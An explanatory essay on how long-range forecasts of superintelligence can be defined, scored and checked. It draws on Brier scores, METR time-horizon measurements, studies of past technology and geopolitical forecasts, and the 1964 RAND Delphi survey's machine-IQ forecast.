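# How accurate are long-range forecasts of superintelligence, and how might they fail?

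## What is a long-range forecast of superintelligence, and how is one scored?

Superintelligence means an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A long-range forecast of superintelligence is a claim, made ten or more years ahead, about whether or when people will build it, what it will be like, or what will follow. Mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have published such forecasts since the 1950s, and enough of their dates have passed to compare them with events. A fair comparison requires an agreed definition of superintelligence and a rule for scoring each claim against its outcome.

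### What the word means

The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician Irving John Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The argument depends on the word "all", because a machine that outdid everyone at chess and chemistry but not at designing machines would not start an explosion. Outdoing everyone at designing machines might be enough to start one, though, even if the machine could do nothing else well and so did not meet Good's definition.

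The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a looser standard in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Under Good's definition, a machine doesn't qualify if even one gifted person can match it in one intellectual activity. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few such exceptions. His definition also isn't limited to machines, so a biologically enhanced brain could qualify.

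Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a lower bar than superintelligence. It matches people across virtually all cognitive tasks. If Good was right about an intelligence explosion, superintelligence might follow within months; if not, the gap could last decades. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition depends on effects rather than ability, so a superintelligence that never left the laboratory wouldn't qualify, but millions of cheap, dependable and rather ordinary artificial workers could.

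Forecasters also define milestones short of superintelligence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system would be superhuman at one profession, so the 2027 date is not itself a forecast of superintelligence.

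### Four kinds of claim

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) defines a prediction as anything that constrains what we expect of the future. This covers much more than dates, although most people look for a date. The paper quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell machine from human. A forecaster may attach a probability to a single date or give a timeline, which is a series of dates with a probability for each, such as 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2045.

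A conditional has the form "if someone builds X, Y follows". One of Armstrong and Sotala's examples comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 1994 that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. Nobody can test a conditional until its first half comes true. Good's intelligence explosion is also a conditional. Good separately thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, and the failure of that forecast does not affect the explosion argument.

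A scenario is a connected story of future events, though Armstrong and Sotala use the word for conditionals in general. A long scenario is hard to get right because every event in it has to happen. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

Some forecasts claim that something is impossible. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could match a human mind, because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that a formal system cannot prove about itself. A single working machine would refute such a claim, but no number of years without one would confirm it. Impossibility claims also tend to rule out less than they first appear to. Armstrong and Sotala discuss Bruce Edmonds's argument that no intelligence can do better than average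 in every possible circumstance. That argument still allows for a program that beats every human in every situation humans will ever meet, which is all that a forecast of superintelligence requires.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time, events at 30% about 30% of the time, and so on. Calibration is a property of a whole record. The usual measure for a single forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Write the forecast as a probability *p*, and the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is then

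(*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. (Brier's original version counts the error on both outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25 without providing any information, so 0.25 is a natural score to beat. Confident forecasts beat it only if they are right often enough. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 90% chance and 90 happen, the average score is 0.09. If only 60 happen, the average is 0.33, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

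Squaring the error also means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who states 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while one who states 90% has a worse expected score of 0.25. In general, stating *q* when the true chance is *p* adds (*q* − *p*)² to the expected score. But good calibration is not enough for a good score. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

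These scoring methods work poorly for superintelligence because it can arrive for the first time only once. Suppose that in 2005 one person gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2025 and another gave it 60%. It didn't arrive, so they score 0.81 and 0.36. But a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% forecasts fail one time in ten, and this may have been one of those failures. The miss is still evidence, because it had a 10% chance of happening if the first forecaster was right and a 40% chance if the second was. A reader who began undecided between them should now favour the second by four to one. That far from refutes the first forecast, and nobody can rerun the twenty years to collect more cases. Splitting a timeline into several dated forecasts does not help much, since one late arrival makes all of them miss together.

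Forecasters can publish many smaller forecasts that resolve sooner. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast much too conservative. In November METR's best figure was 27 hours. If that stands at the end of the year, the implied 80% forecast of "more than 15 hours" scores 0.04, and so does the 20% forecast of "more than 40". Those would be good scores, but by November METR had moved to harder tasks because the models had nearly exhausted the old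 ones. Even a forecast this precise depends on a test that may change before the forecast is scored.

A vague forecast cannot be scored because it gives no clear outcome to put into the formula. Armstrong and Sotala cite the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040. Readers have to study his paper to find out what would count as an Omega point and, more importantly, what would not. Armstrong and Sotala recommend extracting the falsifiable part of any loose prediction. They also warn against using this exercise to strengthen a favoured argument or weaken a disliked one, which is most tempting once the outcome is known.

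### What AI can and cannot do in December 2026

Whoever judges a forecast whose date has come needs a reading of the present, and the present reading is very uneven.

METR's time horizon, the quantity in Cotra's forecast, is the best-known gauge. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. AI agents then attempt the same tasks repeatedly, and METR fits a curve showing how each agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In March 2025 the best models had time horizons of about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,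 2026) estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI works alone; agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The people whom METR times also start each task without prior context, like a new contractor, so a task rated at eight hours may take an experienced employee much less time.

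Two re-analyses examined how reliable the trend is. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, varied how the analysis treats the times people took. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The horizons are therefore less certain than their doubling time, and with an error of that size, a figure of 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62.

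When a computer can check the answer, the best AI systems now solve problems that the best humans had failed to solve for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November, as did AI-written proofs from both Anthropic and OpenAI of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. However, after OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results on October 6, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

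Agents do less well on ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The researchers changed what they delegated between March and October, so better choices of task may explain part of the gain. Success also varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 75% failure rate on complex code for running models.

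Those rates suggest a 50% horizon of two or three hours inside OpenAI, compared with METR's 27. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) takes a gap of this kind as proof that the popular charts mislead. At an 80% success rate, he puts METR-style estimates at 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. These multiples are shaky because Naam infers the METR-style estimates from a general index of AI ability, and because some of the tasks that employees delegate may be impossible for anyone. METR's contractors also lack context that would speed them up, which accounts for some of the difference. But other evidence also suggests that models do worse on real work than METR's horizons imply. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two leaders, real tasks from the research institute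 Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such work, up from "clearly below" a year earlier.

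By Good's definition, then, no existing system is superintelligent, since people still do better at several intellectual activities. Bostrom's looser wording does not change the verdict: judging which research is worth doing, or producing an analysis that an employer would accept, is too large a part of thinking to pass as an exception to "virtually all". The same evidence rules out human-level AI as defined above. Someone who counted only self-contained tasks with checkable answers could argue that AI has reached it, and a definition confined to proving stated theorems would already make the best systems superhuman. A forecaster who in 2000 wrote "by 2026 machines will out-prove the best mathematicians" was right, and one who wrote "by 2026 machines will out-think us" was wrong, though the two may have pictured the same machine. (Wording shifts the answers of surveyed experts in much the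 same way.)

Good's conditional is harder to classify. The Rundown AI reports that METR estimates Anthropic's models have been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI assistance probably explains most of the increase. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. If the estimate is right, AI is already speeding up AI development, although no machine has yet met the definition from which Good derived the intelligence explosion.

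### Six forms of error

A Brier score registers whether an event happened by its date. Most of what can go wrong with a forecast of superintelligence lies in the words around the date, and takes a reader to find. The errors take six main forms:

- The date is wrong: the machine comes decades earlier or later than the forecaster expected.
- The definition is wrong or missing, so that the forecast comes true on one reading and fails on another.
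- The forecaster expects the wrong kind of machine, for instance a program of hand-written rules or a copied human brain, when the one that arrives has learned from text.
- The forecast has too much detail, and fails as a whole because some of its many parts do, even if the general direction was right.
- The end point is wrong: AI becomes powerful, perhaps transformative, and never becomes superintelligent.
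- The order of technologies is wrong, and something other than superintelligence transforms the world first.

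## How accurate have long-range forecasts been in other fields?

Nobody can yet measure how often each of these errors spoils a forecast of superintelligence, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet. But the target dates have passed for many forecasts about weapons, computers, medicine and national borders, and several researchers have scored them, reporting hit rates from under 10% to almost 90%. Some of that spread is due to differences in forecasters' skill, but much more is due to differences in the scoring rules.

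### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy makes grants that may take decades to succeed, so it wanted to know how well people can forecast that far ahead. Its researcher Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence about forecasts of ten years or more. Most of what he found was anecdotal, consisting of a few old forecasts that believers in long-range forecasting cite because they seem prescient and a few that sceptics cite because they failed badly. A proper experiment would test several methods on many questions and then wait at least ten years for the answers. Muehlhauser instead checked old forecasts, which is quicker, but concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from them.

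Many long-range forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. If chess is enough, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Another 1964 forecast was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people, millions or billions. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check (it reached about 370).

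Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check if nobody recorded the figures. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000, so they had to guess from the years on either side.

Few old forecasts include a probability. At best the forecaster wrote "possibly" or "likely", which mean very different things to different readers. Without probabilities, a hit rate is hard to interpret. Someone who gets half their forecasts right is well calibrated if they gave each a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each 90%.

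Hit rates also depend on how hard the questions were. A forecaster can get a high hit rate by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. To detect skill, a scorer needs to compare the forecasts with answers to the same questions from a simple method, such as polling educated people at the time or extending the trend in a straight line. Old forecasting exercises rarely include such a comparison.

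The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. Rival forecasters rarely competed on the same questions, and Muehlhauser found no evidence that anyone connected with even the most prominent long-range studies had gone back to check the results. He adds two problems that affect what we can learn from the forecasts more than how accurate they were. Researchers seldom assigned forecasting methods at random, so it is unclear why some forecasts did better than others. Accuracy on one type of question, such as which party will control a legislature, also may not predict accuracy on the questions a grantmaker asks.

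Muehlhauser also commissioned the study that supplied most of these examples, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). Mullins set out to check at least 400 old forecasts and test which methods and subjects had produced the most accurate ones. Muehlhauser found these results hard to learn from too, partly for the same reasons.

### Technology forecasts

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities rate the forecasts independently. The scale ran from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), with 3 for things that had not happened but still might. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology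 Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45% of the forecasts passed, meaning that their average rating was 2 or lower.

The best-rated items included cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. Two of the four worst-rated items were about human hibernation, and the other two were nuclear explosives for mining and inexpensive missile defence. The judges agreed most about plainly worded items and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

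Albright also sorted the list into nine fields. The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, and no more than 50% in any other field. Albright's explanation is that computing capability was already rising steadily in 1967 and costs were falling steadily, so a forecaster who extended both trends would get most of the applications right; hibernation had no such trend.

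Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that a "responsible opinion" could be found in favour of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of those opinions. That is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser found a clue in their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83%, so they must have put the first hundred higher than that. If they had given each of the hundred a 90% chance, their Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser doesn't find this convincing, since hundreds of its statements read most naturally as predictions.

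An innovation on Kahn and Wiener's list could arrive at any time before 2000. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues instead studied forecasts that named a year. They counted a forecast as accurate if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 was accurate if the event happened between 2014 and 2026. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead met this standard, but only 14% of longer ones did.

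Fye and colleagues tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the time horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods produced the most accurate forecasts. Consulting experts produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, though often not near the stated date. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are better at predicting when. They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect a technology too late as too early, contrary to the common belief that technologists are always too optimistic. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, but the researchers could not tell why from the data.

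Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favourable result. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare from works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a thriller by a serving intelligence officer. Nearly all the forecasts were for 2020. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 judgements. A forecast counted as true if any technologically developed country had fully tested the system it described, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally, and the judges could give part marks. The average mark was 0.76.

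Forecasts about information technology were more accurate here as well. The 38 forecasts about sensing, command, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about guns, missiles, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65, a gap that would rarely arise by chance.

Some of Kott and Perconti's choices made the record look better than it was. They left out forecasts that were too vague to assess, such as a "growing role of information", and used judges who worked for the institution the forecasts were meant to serve. They also changed claims that technology X might be available if research went well to "X will be available", which could hurt a careful forecaster. The change makes a claim easier to mark but discards the author's uncertainty, so the 0.76 figure does not measure calibration. Nor did they count technologies that had arrived by 2020 without anyone on their list predicting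 them, which they regard as a more serious gap. As a result, a forecaster could get full marks despite missing the most important invention of the period.

The three studies define success so differently that their rates are not comparable:

| Study | What counts as a success | Horizon | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | Judges rate it, on average, at least a good prediction that has materialised | 33 years | about 45% |
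| Fye and colleagues | The event happens close to the named year | 11 years or more | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | A working system exists somewhere by the deadline | 20–30 years | 76% |

Suppose a 1996 forecast predicted a new missile for 2020 and an army had it by 2003. Kott and Perconti would score the forecast as fully accurate, but it would fail under Fye and colleagues' rule because the missile arrived ten years outside the permitted range. Fye and colleagues also dropped forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so their 14% does not cover the horizons that the other two studies examined. The stricter rule is the relevant one for superintelligence timelines, because a forecast of 2060 would be seriously wrong if superintelligence arrived in 2030, even though it would exist by the deadline.

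### Twenty-five years of world politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of Muehlhauser's problems by asking forecasters in 1988 and 1997 for numerical probabilities on precise questions, some of which did not fully resolve until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes. Tetlock's team chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a "sporting chance".

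Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it more accurately than non-specialists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 across the three horizons, compared with 0.057. A forecaster who knew in advance how often nuclear proliferation would occur, and gave that frequency every time, would have scored about 0.08. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than the known-frequency method, which would have scored about 0.13.

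Longer horizons reduced accuracy less than many sceptics would expect, at least for the specialists. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues measured how well the forecasters told events from non-events. Their measure is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Proliferation specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, and non-specialists scored 0.93 and 0.89. On borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

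Tetlock and colleagues adopt an explanation from one of the commentators, the political scientist Daniel Treisman. He proposed that expertise helps when causes are regular enough for specialists to learn but not so regular that everyone can see them. Specialists can check which countries have the means and motives needed to build a nuclear bomb, but borders change for too many local reasons for specialists to learn a pattern.

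The evidence is thin, though. Only three of the candidate countries acquired nuclear weapons (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and the 1988 group had just four proliferation specialists. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They answered in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round anything below about 5% down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also tested whether the result would hold if history had gone differently. The specialists had given Iran a 52% chance on average, and their advantage grew slightly when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons. It shrank a little when they assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had done so as well. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they asked easy questions in a calm period.

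Tournaments over shorter periods offer a hint about how accuracy changes as forecasts reach further ahead. The forum post *How feasible is long range forecasting* quotes Muehlhauser on superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in such tournaments. Their accuracy fell only slowly as the time before a question closed increased from about 125 to 375 days. He says this is compatible with a slow decline over many years, but admits that we can't know. Forecasts made about a year ahead are limited evidence for how accurate forecasts about 2050 will be.

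### Two verdicts on the futurists

Professional forecasters and people who write about the future rarely answer questions as clearly defined as Tetlock's. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that nobody has ever been good at this sort of prediction, so in 2022 he had the consultancy Arb Research collect forecasts by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and none of their fiction, and rated each forecast on how difficult it was and whether it came true.

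Asimov and Clarke got about half of their forecasts right, mostly at horizons of 30 years or more. Heinlein got about 35% right. Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Heinlein's correct forecasts were often obvious, such as that there would be no time travel, and many of his wrong ones were about space. Karnofsky thought the three writers' record looked "fine", meaning mediocre but far from hopeless given how little work they had put into their forecasts.

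The software engineer Dan Luu graded forecasts by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and came to a much harsher conclusion. The business author Patrick Dixon scored highest, with 10%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, and others had made almost no forecasts clear enough to grade. Luu blames a shallow grasp of the subjects, a habit of applying one or two big ideas to everything, and a failure to study past mistakes. People who knew their field deeply did better, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 4.5 out of nine on forecasts about software. But Luu chose these comparison cases from memory, partly because they had good records, and many of Yegge's forecasts looked only five to ten years ahead.

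Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly because they examined different people, but more because they scored forecasts differently. Luu gave Yegge 4.5 out of nine (50%) on the forecasts as written, but thought seven or eight (78% or 89%) would be fair if getting the general direction right were enough.

The same forecast can receive different grades. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that a continent-wide radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb marked this correct, apparently because of autopilots and an airborne military command post. A reader objected that Heinlein had meant active control by a central computer. Arb changed the grade to "ambiguous", but the reader still considered the forecast completely wrong.

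Assessments differ most for Ray Kurzweil, whose 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and later decades. In a widely repeated count of 147 forecasts Kurzweil had made since the 1990s, including those for 2009, 115 were rated correct and 12 more "essentially correct", meaning a year or two out, for a total of 86%. An article repeating that figure cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's forecasts in support, but Luu graded the list and arrived at 7%. Other scorers assessed the book's forecasts for 2009 in 2013 and its forecasts for 2019 in 2020. Karnofsky rated Kurzweil's overall record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive but with some notable hits.

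Allowing for lateness explains little of the gap, because the score is still 78% without the 12 near misses. The two lists may not match exactly, but most of the difference must come from how each judge interprets the wording. For example, Luu lists a forecast by Kurzweil that self-driving cars would be in general use by 2019. That year a few driverless taxis were operating in the suburbs of Phoenix. A lenient judge could call the forecast roughly right because of those taxis, while a strict one would mark it wrong because ordinary traffic still had human drivers. Other forecasts fail under either standard, such as the one that computers would have switched from transistors to carbon nanotubes by 2019.

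Strict marking is better for people who plan to act on a forecast as written, since a business that planned for general use in 2019 would have lost money. Lenient marking is better for identifying who noticed where technology was heading, but it is easier to abuse, because a judge who already admires the forecaster can nearly always find some sense in which the forecast came true. Neither Luu nor Karnofsky had a baseline, so we can't tell from their figures whether an ordinary well-read person of the time would have done better or worse.

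### The missing reference class

Forecasters usually begin with a reference class, a set of past cases whose frequencies they use to judge the new one. Superintelligence has never happened, so it has no past frequency of its own. Choosing a reference class is hard even for familiar events. Tetlock and colleagues point out that including unlikely candidates such as Iceland and Fiji lowers the calculated rate of nuclear proliferation. They counted only plausible candidates and got a rate of 12% over 25 years.

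The expected accuracy of a superintelligence forecast depends almost entirely on which class of past forecasts it is compared with. "Superintelligence by 2045" is both a forecast about computing, a class in which Albright's panel found 80% correct, and a long-range forecast with a date attached, a class in which Fye and colleagues found 14% correct.

Treating superintelligence as a class of its own doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that all we know is that an event has failed to happen for *n* years. Assume that its yearly chance is constant but unknown, and that before those years every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The probability that it happens within the next *T* years is then

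*T* / (*n* + *T* + 1)

This follows from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. The answer depends heavily on when the count of failures begins:

| Count begins | Years without superintelligence | Chance in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks began to dominate image recognition | 14 | 57% |
| 1956, when AI research got its name | 70 | 22% |
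| The beginnings of farming | about 10,000 | 0.2% |

The formula gives no basis for choosing one row over another. It also assumes that the chance is the same every year, which is implausible for a technology whose funding and computing power have grown so quickly. To do better, a forecaster needs evidence about how AI is developing, and how well they reason from that evidence then matters more than any base rate.

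Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found forecasts about computing more accurate than most, which is a reason to take forecasts about the price and power of computers seriously. But nobody in 1967 or 1990 could use the trend in computing costs to predict when powerful computers would lead to a mind that surpasses people's. In Treisman's terms, proliferation specialists succeeded because they knew what a country needs to make a bomb, and there is no agreed list of what is needed to make a superintelligence.

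Effort might make up for some of this. Karnofsky argues that forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust than Asimov's because the forecasters spend far longer on them, weigh opposing arguments, state probabilities and often practise calibration. One commenter on his essay guessed that serious reports do slightly worse because their writers want to look respectable. The studies above cannot show who is right, because none compared careful forecasts with casual ones on the same long-range questions.

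The nearest thing to a test is a set of forecasts about another event with a base rate of zero, the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely this was. The proliferation specialists put the risk over 25 years at 11% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. Had one happened within ten years, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. As Tetlock and colleagues observe, an unexpected event will always make the best forecasters lose their lead if they were more dismissive of it than everyone else.

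They would prefer a logarithmic score for catastrophes, which penalizes a forecaster by −ln(*p*) when an event to which they gave probability *p* happens. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, only a little worse than the 0.81 for one who gave it 10%. The logarithmic penalty is twice as large for the 1% forecast, at 4.6 rather than 2.3, which gives forecasters a stronger reason not to round a small chance down to zero. The logarithmic score doesn't help show whether the specialists or the others were more accurate about the risk over a full century, since their averages were 40% and 42% and the forecast period ends in 2097.

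## What did early predictions of thinking machines say, and how did their dates turn out?

The first generation of AI researchers readily gave dates for thinking machines. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to do any human work by 1985, and Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000. Both were wrong. Larger groups of experts also gave dates in surveys in 1964 and 1972. The 1972 group was far more cautious than Simon or Good, although people often cite failures like theirs as proof that experts always expect AI too soon. Most of the dates in both surveys have now passed.

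### The RAND study of 1964

In 1963 and 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US military, asked experts to predict when inventions and social changes would occur, up to fifty years ahead. It approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire (Gordon and Helmer, 1964, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*). Just over half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. The outsiders included Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor and the philosopher Carl Hempel. Six panels covered one subject each, namely scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, weapons and the prevention of war.

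Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, which surveys experts in rounds and lets them revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. The panellists did not debate face to face, so a forceful speaker could not sway them and nobody had to defend a view already stated in public. They answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first, they named developments that they thought might happen. In the second, they received the combined list and, for each item, divided a probability of 100% among periods that ended with "later than 2013" and "never".

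Gordon and Helmer used these answers to work out the year by which each panellist gave the item an even chance. They summarised each panel's dates by the median and the two quartiles, with half the dates falling between the quartiles and a quarter on either side. In the third questionnaire, they told the panellists where the panel agreed and asked those with outlying dates to explain them. In the fourth, they passed on the dissenters' reasons and asked for dates again.

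Gordon and Helmer also reworded items between rounds when panellists seemed to be reading them differently, and the predicted dates could then change by decades. The science panel's median for the widespread use of personality-changing drugs went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Gordon and Helmer could only guess whether the new wording, the passage of time or changes in the panel had caused the shift.

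### A machine with an IQ above 150

The automation panel's item on machine intelligence went through three versions. In the first, panelists were asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, which is close to a question about superintelligence. At least a quarter of the panel answered "never". The science panel considered an almost identical item and agreed that this would not happen within fifty years, if ever.

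Gordon and Helmer found the wording ambiguous and replaced it. In the third questionnaire, they asked about a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". In the fourth, they added that comprehending meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. They also told the panel that most members thought the machine was at least 20 years away, while a minority expected it sooner because researchers would by then have solved problems such as general pattern recognition.

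The median answer was 1995 in the third round, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the fourth and last round it was 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. The narrower range may partly reflect changes in who answered, rather than experts reasoning their way to agreement. The automation panel grew from ten members in the second round to 19 in the fourth. Only 15% of everyone who served on it answered all four questionnaires, and 42% answered just one.

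The new wording made the forecast much easier to check, but it also turned a question about superintelligence into one about a test score. A machine could pass the test without being the most significant intelligence on earth, or even being able to do office work competently. Gordon and Helmer were less precise in their sketch of the year 2000, where they predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser found that phrase too vague to judge, although the forecast item it was based on was fairly precise.

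No machine met the condition in 1990 or 2000. AI systems that could read both English questions and diagrams came into wide public use in 2023. The date when one first scored above 150 is uncertain because it depends on the test and on whether its questions were in the training data. Whichever date is used, the panel's median was about three decades too early.

The panel also agreed unusually closely about the IQ machine. Across the whole study, if the median was *x* years ahead, the quartiles were typically at about two thirds of *x* and five thirds of *x*, so the gap between them was on average about *x* years. For an event 26 years away, that would put the quartiles at 1981 and 2007, but the actual quartiles for the IQ machine were only 16 years apart.

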